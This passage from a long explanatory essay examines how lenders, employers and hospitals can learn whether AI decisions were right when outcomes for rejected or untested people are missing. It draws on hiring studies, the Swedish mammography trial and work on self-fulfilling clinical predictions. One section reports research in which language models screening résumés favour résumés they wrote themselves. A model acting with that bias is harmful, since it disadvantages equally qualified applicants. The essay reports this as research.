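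When a loan officer overrides the model to approve an applicant, the lender eventually learns from the repayment record who was right. It gets no such record if the officer overrides the model to refuse someone. A lender that judges overrides only by their outcomes will therefore learn when its officers are too generous but not when they are too cautious. To learn about both, it could let the model's decision stand in a random share of the cases that officers want to change.

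### What supervisors ask for

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. It also recommends that banks keep monitoring their models as products, clients and markets change. If a model keeps missing the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.

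The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not mention overrides or the missing outcomes of refused applicants. A bank could therefore find that its predictions closely match defaults among its borrowers and still not know whether it is refusing the right people.

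The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, though banks remain responsible for controlling the risks of using them. The regulators said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, and they could use that request to ask how banks check their refusals.

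The EU's AI Act classifies AI credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the Act's accuracy requirement is relevant to it. A lender that tests a model only on approved borrowers can greatly overestimate its accuracy. In one of Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, such a test predicted that 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, while the true figure was 21%.

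## What do employers learn about applicants that software rejects?

A lender eventually finds out whether an approved applicant repays, but an employer may never get such a clear answer about someone it hires. The employer sees performance only for the people it hires, and only after months. In many jobs, the only record is a manager's rating, which is itself a judgement label.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a large American company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and only one in ten interviews led to a hire. Of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, only 296 had a performance rating. About one worker in eight got the highest of three ratings, so a model would have had perhaps 40 examples of top-rated employees to learn from.

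### Predicting the recruiter or predicting the work

Because performance labels are scarce, developers often train hiring models on an earlier outcome. The numbers in this table come from the same company.

| What the model predicts | Applicants with a label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a recruiter offers an interview | 48,719 | The model copies the recruiters, including their mistakes |
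| Whether the company hires the person, counting everyone without an interview as a failure | 48,719 | A recruiter's rejection becomes proof that the applicant was unsuitable |
| Whether the company hires the person, among those it interviewed | 2,617 | Some kinds of applicant hardly appear in the data |
| Performance rating | 296 | There are few labels, and they are managers' opinions |

The second approach resembles labelling every refused borrower as a defaulter, which did the most harm in the tests on Monedo's loans. But the second approach can work, and Cowgill (2020) shows in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that the result depends on how inconsistent the recruiters were.

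Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose between a graduate of an elite university and a graduate of an ordinary one. 60% of the ordinary graduates would pass the interview, compared with 30% of the elite graduates. Recruiters prefer the elite graduate but still pick the ordinary one 40% of the time. The records then show offers for 0.4 × 60% = 24% of ordinary graduates and 0.6 × 30% = 18% of elite ones. A model trained on these records will always choose the ordinary graduate, so 60% of its choices will pass, compared with 42% of the recruiters' choices.

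If the recruiters had picked the ordinary graduate only 20% of the time, the records would show 12% for the ordinary graduate and 24% for the elite one. The model would then choose the elite graduate every time and do worse than the recruiters, who occasionally made the right choice. The recruiters' inconsistent choices served as an accidental experiment, but a model that replaces them chooses consistently, so its records contain no such experiments for the next model to learn from.

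Cowgill tested a model of this kind at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The model scored about 40,000 applicants and gave about 800 at least a 10% chance of an offer. A computer randomly sent each of the 800, with equal probability, either straight to an interview or to the usual human screening. People who didn't know about the trial still conducted the interviews and decided on offers.

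Human screeners interviewed about half of the applicants they received from this group. Automatic interviews added another 30 interviews per 100 applicants, and about 37% of these led to an offer, or 11 more offers per 100 applicants. The extra interviewees, all of whom the recruiters would have rejected, passed more often than applicants whom both the model and the recruiters favoured. Those who joined the company also wrote more code, a crude measure of productivity.

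The coin flip applied only to people the model had approved. Everyone else went to the recruiters as before and made up about 70% of the company's hires from this pool. The company had set the 10% threshold partly to limit the number of interviews, so a lower score didn't mean that an applicant was unsuitable. If it had interviewed only applicants the model approved, it would have lost those hires and the evidence that the model had screened out people worth hiring.

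### A bonus for uncertainty

Li and colleagues replace accidental experiments with deliberate ones. They treat hiring as a contextual bandit, a type of problem named after slot machines. A decision-maker chooses repeatedly, sees results only for the options it chose, and has to balance using what it knows against learning more. Their model gives each applicant the score

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

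For an applicant with characteristics *x*, the uncertainty is √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ*V*⁻¹(*x* − *x̄*)), where *x̄* is the average applicant and *V* measures how much each characteristic varied in the training data. It is large for people who differ from the average in ways the company has rarely seen.

For example, one applicant might have a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and another a chance of 9% with an uncertainty of 5 points. Their scores are 15.9 and 18.8, so the second applicant gets the interview. The company then adds the result to the training data. As it interviews more people like the second applicant, their uncertainty bonus shrinks, and if they do badly, their predicted chance falls too.

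The company never used this model. Li and colleagues ran it on nearly 40,000 applications from January 2018 to April 2019, alongside an ordinary model that made the same kind of prediction without the bonus. Each model chose as many applicants as the recruiters had. Many of those applicants never had an interview, so the researchers estimated the quality of the choices in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at applicants the company had interviewed. They ranked these applicants with the bonus model and again with a model of the recruiters' preferences, and took the top half of each ranking. The company had hired 17% of the applicants who were only in the bonus model's top half and 6% of those who were only in the recruiter model's top half.

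They then gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the models' other choices. On this estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the people the ordinary model chose and 27% of those the bonus model chose, compared with 10% of the recruiters' choices. This assumes that recruiters had no useful information that was missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw little more than a standardized résumé. It also requires that every applicant the models chose had some chance of being picked for an interview by the recruiters, and the estimated chances were all above zero.

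The third method used differences in leniency among the people who screened résumés. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and a screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more of them than one at the 25th. If screeners could spot hidden talent, the strict ones' choices should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Li and colleagues also estimated hiring rates for borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their screener was lenient. The rate was 8.5% for those with high scores from the bonus model and 6.3% for those with low scores. This difference favors the model but is small enough to be due to chance. The models probably chose better than the recruiters, though perhaps not by as much as the weighted estimates suggest.

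The two models chose very different people. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the recruiters' choices, 4.2% of the ordinary model's and 24.3% of the bonus model's. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the bonus model's data, the share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%. Because it explored, the bonus model led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model, but this gap had closed by the end of the period.

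Exploration also helps with concept drift. In a simulation, Li and colleagues made Black applicants steadily more likely to succeed during 2018. The bonus model detected the change much sooner than the ordinary model, which selected so few Black applicants for interviews that it had little data on their outcomes.

All these results use the company's hiring decisions as the ground truth. If its interviewers undervalue a certain kind of person, the bonus model will learn to do the same after enough interviews. The evaluation also relied on the screeners' disagreements, which a company using one fixed model would not have.

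### When AI conducts the interview

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) automated a different step, the interview. Working with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, they randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a person or the AI, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Human recruiters made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardized test.

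Of the applicants interviewed by humans, 8.70% received an offer, compared with 9.73% of those interviewed by AI. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to get the job and still be in it a month later. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

The offer rates are an imperfect test of the AI's interviewing, because the only human interviews recruiters reviewed were their own, and they may have judged the AI's more generously. Retention is better evidence, since a generous recruiter can't keep a poor employee in a job. The experiment shows that AI can collect the information for a hiring decision, but not how well it would make the decision or how the 90% of applicants without an offer would have performed.

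*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) did follow rejected applicants. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. A year later, the researchers found about 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn, regardless of their scores. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job or held a senior one.

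This is the hiring equivalent of checking a credit bureau for loans from competitors, and it has similar weaknesses. A new job shows that another employer liked the applicant, who may still be bad at the work. The AI tool is also popular with large companies. If some of the applicants' later employers used it too, its scores may have helped cause the results they predicted. The tool itself also depends on human labels, because its developers trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews.

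### Résumés written by models

Many applicants now use a language model to write or improve their résumé, and many employers use one to read it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. When the same models compared résumés, most strongly favoured their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

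In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for résumés it had written by 17% to 63%. Newer models have replaced those in the study, such as GPT-4o, so the effect may have changed in size.

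Cowgill's model counted words such as "served" and "directed", which might hint at a person's leadership style. If a chatbot chose the words, they mostly reflect the chatbot's usual wording, which makes the résumé a worse input. The same résumé no longer means what it meant in the training data, which is another case of concept drift.

The model's preference for résumés it wrote can also bias the labels. Suppose 500 applicants write their own résumés and 500 equally able applicants use the employer's model to write theirs. The model shortlists 50 of the first group and 80 of the second, and human interviewers hire 40% of each shortlist, or 20 and 32 people. If the employer counts everyone who missed the shortlist as a failure, the success rates are 4% and 6.4%. The next model trained on these labels will learn that model-written résumés belong to better applicants, although the interviewers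 found no difference.

An employer that counted only the people it interviewed would find a rate of 40% in both groups and avoid this mistake. But that correction comes from the human interviewers, and the employer loses it if it starts using the model's shortlist as the label.

### What a bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to obtain an independent bias audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share it selects from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio.

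Li and colleagues published enough figures to estimate these ratios for the company they studied, with Black and Hispanic applicants grouped together.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 0.22 | 1 | 0.68 | 32% |
| Bonus model | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 27% |

An audit of selection rates would produce the three middle columns. They are useful because they show how rarely the ordinary model selects Black and Hispanic applicants, and how much less often the bonus model selects Asian applicants than others. Auditors can calculate these ratios for every applicant straight away because they don't need ground truth about ability. Without that ground truth, however, the ratios can't show whether the rejections were right.

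The impact ratio can be 1 even when the software seriously fails one group. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would do the job well, and the software selects 100 people from each. In the first group it selects 80 of the good applicants and wrongly rejects 20. In the second it selects only 10, no better than a lottery, and wrongly rejects 90.

The EU's AI Act requires accuracy, and checking accuracy takes ground truth. But the Act's high-risk duties for recruitment systems don't apply until December 2027, as The Next Web's *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls* notes.

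Employers could get some of the missing labels by interviewing a random sample of the people their software rejects. This takes staff time, but it is less risky than a lender's lottery because the employer doesn't have to hire anyone who interviews badly. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, interviewing 1% of the applicants rejected in 2018 and early 2019 would have added about 380 interviews to the nearly 2,300 it held. If 19 of them had led to a hire, the company could have estimated that it had turned away about 1,900 people it would have hired. Only about 50 of the 380 would have been Black or Hispanic, so the company would have had to sample the smaller groups more heavily to compare mistakes between groups.

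## Where does medical ground truth come from when AI reads or treats?

A hospital can't biopsy a random sample of the women its software classifies as healthy, the way an employer can interview a random sample of the applicants its software rejects, because a biopsy is unpleasant and almost none of the women would benefit. But medicine has one advantage over hiring and content moderation, which is that a missed cancer often keeps growing until somebody notices it, and a cancer registry then records the diagnosis. A health service can therefore learn about some of its mistakes years later, even if no doctor looked at the original scan.

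### From one reader's opinion to a cancer registry

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. They can refer a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decide together. If suspicion remains, the clinic calls the woman back for more tests, which may include a biopsy. Each step produces a label, and a cancer registry adds another if a woman the clinic sent home turns out to have cancer.

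| Source of the label | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One reader's opinion | Minutes | Readers miss cancers and disagree with each other |
| Consensus of a panel | Days | Panel members can share a blind spot |
| Biopsy | Days or weeks | Only patients under suspicion have one |
| Later diagnosis in a registry | Years | The cancer may be new, or the record incomplete |

The first two are judgement labels. A pathologist who examines a biopsy also makes a judgement, but from the tissue itself.

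### Tests that only suspicious patients get

Biopsies are better evidence than opinions, but they lead to verification bias, a medical problem related to selective labels. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. Thyroid nodules pose the same problem. According to *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, pathology results generally exist only for nodules that surgeons removed, so models trained and tested on those patients probably look better than they are.

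In an invented example, an AI reads mammograms from 10,000 women, 70 of whom have cancer. The table shows the truth, which the clinic doesn't know.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the mammogram | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| AI does not flag it | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

The AI's recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is 50 out of 70, or 71%, and its false positive rate is 1.5%. The clinic biopsies all 200 women the AI flags. Another 100 women have a biopsy for other reasons, mostly because they found a lump, and 5 of them have cancer. Among the 300 women with a biopsy result, the AI catches 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. It also flags 150 of the 245 women without cancer, an apparent false positive rate of 61%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how both rates are overestimated when doctors mainly verify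 positive results.

Scaling up the biopsy results would not correct this, because women with lumps are much more likely than others to have cancer. If 5% of the biopsied women without a flag had cancer, applying that rate to all 9,800 would give 490 cancers and put the AI's sensitivity at only 9%, which is far too low. Choosing the 100 women at random would remove this bias, but the estimate would be almost useless. There is an 82% chance that none of the 100 would have cancer, which would put the estimated sensitivity at 100%. A single cancer among them would count as 98, and the estimate would drop to 34%. Statistical corrections therefore work poorly when a test misses few cases.

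Researchers often use a weaker check for patients with negative results. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with a normal or nearly normal scan had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Cancer registries allow a similar check on mammograms, though many researchers don't use them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, calls verification bias the main limitation of the 13 studies it reviewed and counts only seven that linked women with negative screens to a regional or national registry.

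Without follow-up, a study can substantially overstate an AI's sensitivity. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* calculated what would happen if the 70% of mammograms with the lowest AI scores counted as negative. The AI would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening had found (1.8%). It would also have missed 625 of 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%), which are cancers that come to light after a negative screen and before the next one. Sensitivity at this setting would be 98.2% if interval cancers were ignored, but 90.6% if they were included.

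This means that labels from screening favour a model that resembles the radiologists who did the screening. It doesn't make the AI worse than those radiologists, who had missed all 1,812 of the interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial system. The newer one improved only on cancers that radiologists had already found. It gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

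### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden followed women with both negative and positive results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the roughly 7% that scored 10, and one radiologist read almost all the rest. The radiologists could see the score. After their own reading of a mammogram with a high enough score, they also turned on marks showing where the system had found something suspicious.

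The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. If working with AI weakened their unaided reading, the control group's mammograms would have been read less accurately too. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports this effect among endoscopists in one study. Ground truth came from pathology reports, patient records and a regional cancer registry.

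| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its screening found 29% more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. This is strong evidence for using AI to allocate radiologists' time, but not for letting AI work alone, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The radiologists also often disagreed with the system. They called back only 39% of the women whose mammograms it placed in its highest risk category, roughly the top 1%.

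The main question was whether screening would miss cancers that appeared later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction due to AI, although a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

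The researchers could still count missed cancers in the AI group, which had 48,000 fewer readings, because none of the interval-cancer labels depended on a second reader. Women noticed symptoms, pathologists examined the tissue, and the registry, which has no equivalent in content moderation, kept the results.

Screening loses a quick warning when only one radiologist reads a mammogram. Two radiologists reading the same mammogram find out within days if they disagree, but about 49,000 women in the AI group had only one reading, so there was no disagreement to record. Registry data arrive much more slowly. The researchers waited two years for interval cancers to appear and another six months for the registry to record them, and they published the result more than three years after the last mammogram. If a software update made a screening system worse, a programme that relied on its registry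 might use the faulty version for years before finding out.

### What a registry leaves open

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer came to light over the next two years. Since random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, most of the extra ones would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused any harm, in which case the women were overdiagnosed and treated for nothing. Both kinds count as successes when sensitivity is calculated.

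Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance by reporting that both groups had the same number of the least aggressive in situ cancers, which have not invaded surrounding tissue. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, and Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths. Later screening rounds should help show whether the AI found dangerous cancers early. If it did, the control group should have more cancers, and more advanced ones, left to find.

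An interval cancer isn't always a mistake, since a tumour can appear and grow in the two years after a clear mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 and none in the other 82. Software engineers could hope to catch the first kind by improving the model, while the second may call for a different test or more frequent screening. Engineers can't distinguish the two from the registry alone, so they still need radiologists.

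Records of later diagnoses also have gaps. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that local British databases could be missing interval cancers, and added known cases until each screening service's rate matched its nationally reported one. A single hospital's records can be even less complete. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) checked a model that predicts readmission to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, but they could not count patients who had gone to a different hospital.

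How many missed cancers a hospital finds also depends on how hard it looks. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports 18 cancers found a median of 239 days after a negative mammogram. Eight were lumps someone could feel. Nine appeared only on the extra MRI scans the hospital gave high-risk patients, and one showed up by chance on a chest scan. The AI marked the right spot in only 3 of the 18 cases. A hospital that gave no extra MRI scans would have found fewer missed cancers over the same period, and both its radiologists and its AI would have appeared more accurate.

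Extra testing can provide some ground truth sooner. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI rated as high risk. Among those who had an MRI, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The scans help patients and reveal some missed cancers within weeks instead of years. But eligibility depended on the AI's rating, so the trial provides no such early check on women the AI wrongly rated as low risk.

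England began a much larger trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. British women are normally screened every three years, so if the trial follows each woman until her next screen, the last interval cancers will be diagnosed around the end of 2032.

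### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Reading a mammogram doesn't change whether a tumour is there, but predicting an event can change whether it happens, because a doctor may act on the prediction and prevent the event. The record then shows a high-risk patient who stayed well, and a model retrained on such records learns that similar patients are at low risk. Davis and colleagues call this problem confounding by intervention and list it among the open questions in maintaining clinical models. It is a form of performative prediction in which acting on the forecast makes the predicted event less likely.

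Scotland has faced this problem nationally. Its SPARRA tool estimates a person's chance of needing emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Scotland's public health agency calculates a score every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can use it to plan extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Doctors could see and act on version 3 scores throughout that period.

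Suppose that patients with a certain combination of illnesses have a 40% risk of emergency admission under ordinary care. Version 3 of a risk model scores them at 40%, their doctors arrange extra visits, and only 25% are admitted. Version 4, trained on these outcomes, scores such patients at 25%. If doctors reserve the extra visits for patients who score above 30%, these patients lose them, and their risk returns to 40%. Version 4's score was accurate while doctors used version 3, but it would be wrong once version 4 replaced it.

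Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores. In the example, this keeps the warning at 40% and the extra visits in place, but slightly reduces overall accuracy. It is a sensible precaution, but its drawbacks will grow with time. If a new drug lowers the risk to 25% for everyone, the old score will still keep the warning at 40%. The health service would also have to keep running version 3 for as long as it wanted this protection.

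The same problem affects the comparison between versions 3 and 4. Among the 50,000 people whom version 4 rated most at risk, about 4,000 more went on to have an emergency admission or die than among the 50,000 whom version 3 rated highest. Doctors had seen only version 3's scores, so although the gap suggests version 4 is better, part of it is due to version 3 if doctors used its scores to prevent some admissions among its top 50,000. A control group of doctors without any score could settle this, but Liley and colleagues note that SPARRA is available across Scotland, so they can't observe how patients would fare without it.

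Davis and colleagues tracked the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions for the readmission model at Vanderbilt. The ratio may have started to fall in the last year of their data, which could mean that the hospital was looking after patients better or that the model was becoming less accurate.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A prediction can also be self-fulfilling. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it builds a model to predict six-month survival and starts treating only the patients most likely to live that long. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better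 to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

Invented figures show what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The table compares this case with one in which a hospital starts giving high-risk patients a preventive heart drug it has never used before. The low-risk group is the same size as the high-risk group, and 10% of its patients have heart attacks both before and after the hospital starts using the drug. As in the tests on loan data, AUC measures how well the model ranks people.

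| | Result for the group whose treatment changes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy only for likely survivors | Survival falls from 40% to 20% | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Heart drug for high-risk patients | Heart attacks fall from 30% to 15% | Falls from 0.66 to 0.56 |

The harmful model appears to improve because it has widened the difference between the groups. A hospital that judged models by AUC might switch off the helpful one, which appears to get worse because it has narrowed that difference.

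A calibration check would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, since only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has had no effect on outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people whom the treatment neither helped nor harmed. We should therefore expect any useful model to lose some calibration. Engineers may mistake this loss for ordinary drift and retrain the model. The retrained radiotherapy model would forecast 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% would survive, which would seem to confirm that treating them is futile.

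Their proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with a single yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In real hospitals, the AUC may rise or fall for several reasons at once, which makes it an even poorer guide to whether patients are better off. The researchers recommend randomly choosing which doctors get the model and comparing outcomes between the two groups of patients. Like the Swedish trial, this uses outcomes as labels, and it keeps a group whose outcomes the model's predictions have not affected. Comparing patients before and after a model's introduction is cheaper, but other changes in care at the same time could explain the difference.

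### When AI writes the record

Extracting labels from written reports is cheaper than asking doctors to label each scan again. The method assumes that the report records a doctor's own observations. If an AI drafts the report and a radiologist only checks and signs it, the extracted label may be the AI's answer under the radiologist's name.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 chest scans show a nodule, and an AI's draft reports mention the nodule in 40 of those 50, with no false alarms, so its true sensitivity is 80%. A hospital then measures the AI against the signed reports.

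| How radiologists check the drafts | Nodules in signed reports | AI's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully, adding 8 of the 10 missing nodules | 48 | 83% |
| Hastily, adding 2 | 42 | 95% |
| Not at all | 40 | 100% |

The AI looks better when radiologists do a worse job of checking the reports. A model trained on these reports would also learn to treat the omitted nodules as normal tissue. Biopsies would not correct the error soon, because an unreported nodule doesn't lead to a biopsy. Radiologists may not catch most of the omissions. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

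The risk extends to data on patients' outcomes if hospitals collect it from the same records. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes that medical AI keep learning after deployment, using feedback that could include outcomes from electronic health records. Some of these outcomes, such as whether a patient returned to hospital within 30 days, are hard for a drafting tool to distort, but a diagnosis or symptom taken from the text of a note is easier. The paper cites a survey in which 20% of 1,000 British doctors reported using generative AI in their practice, so a hospital may not know which of its notes a model helped to write.

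Hospitals can limit the damage by storing each draft next to the signed version, so analysts can see what the doctor changed. That still doesn't show whether a doctor left a draft unchanged because it was correct or because they hadn't read it. To find out, hospitals would need some radiologists to read a random sample of scans without seeing the drafts.

### What regulators ask for after approval

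Before a product reaches patients, its developer can pay for better ground truth than ordinary care provides. Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets set for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The system is designed so that no specialist needs to check its readings in the clinic, which means that routine use creates no specialist labels to compare with the trial.

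Rosenthal and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 40% of 521 FDA-approved AI devices lacked clinical validation data. They also report that developers usually freeze a medical model when they deploy it and rarely update it afterward. A frozen model can't lose its ability to detect a danger through retraining, but it also can't adapt to new treatments or patients. The FDA has tried to make updates easier through "predetermined change control plans", which let a developer describe future changes in its original application instead of seeking a new approval for each one.

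The FDA's guiding principles also call for monitoring after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that this monitoring seems to focus on predictive performance, and that European Medicines Agency advice on AI in drug development recommends monitoring only that. The radiotherapy model could pass such a check while patients died sooner. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that regulators may sometimes need to require monitoring of treatment decisions and patient outcomes. Rosenthal and colleagues agree that outcomes matter most but warn that outcome data may be the hardest to collect.

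Even a correct performance figure can mislead if readers don't know which patients it covers. At Vanderbilt, a model that warns of suicidal behaviour was right about roughly one in every 19 patients it flagged. In February 2021 this suddenly worsened to one in 136. Davis and colleagues traced the change to the hospital's decision to use the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group, the figure was still about one in 22.

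In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI software from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

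This schedule gives the state human labels from the start and a smaller number afterward. It is reasonable for a low-risk treatment, but the early stages can't rule out uncommon mistakes. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be almost 3%, by the usual 95% standard. After 500 cases without a serious error, it could still be 0.6%. A weekly sample can narrow this further if it is random and large enough.

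The physicians' verdicts are judgement labels and show whether a doctor would have written the same prescription. To learn whether the treatment worked, Nolla would have to contact patients some weeks later, including those who never came back. It would also have to follow up with people who got no prescription from the AI, because physicians who review only prescriptions won't see a patient the AI wrongly turned away.

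## Do the people who remain still give independent judgements?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where a computer has taken over the routine work and the operators stay on to watch it and step in when it fails. The operators get little practice, so their skills decline, and hardly anyone can stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it by hand, but the next generation won't.

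The same could happen to the physicians who check acne prescriptions in Utah or the reviewers Meta is keeping. Their labels are a good check on an AI only if they are independent, meaning that the AI's mistake on a case doesn't make the reviewer more likely to get that case wrong. Reviewers may anchor on the AI's answer, lose their skills, stop paying attention because errors are rare, or retire without trained successors. These problems need different remedies. For example, hiding the AI's answer prevents anchoring but doesn't help a reviewer who can no longer do the job.

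### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, asked 18 clinicians, most of them medical students, to label doctors' notes by finding every mention of a symptom, drug or procedure and matching it to one of more than 400,000 entries in a medical vocabulary. In the second part, most of the clinicians received notes in which software had already labelled about three-quarters of the mentions, and 85% of those labels were correct.

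The clinicians corrected most of the wrong labels, and the median clinician let only 17% through. But they did worse on the mentions that the software had left blank. The median clinician with suggestions marked 58% of these, compared with 74% for those without. Only three people worked without suggestions, so the 74% is a rough figure, but Levy and colleagues also compared people with their own earlier work. The share of such mentions that clinicians found fell by an average of 12% among those who received suggestions and rose by 4% among the others.

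The clinicians didn't notice, and all those who were given suggestions believed the software had made the remaining mentions easier to label. One, whose share had fallen from 63% to 37%, reported double-checking for anything left out. People who had done well in the first part of the study were no less susceptible.

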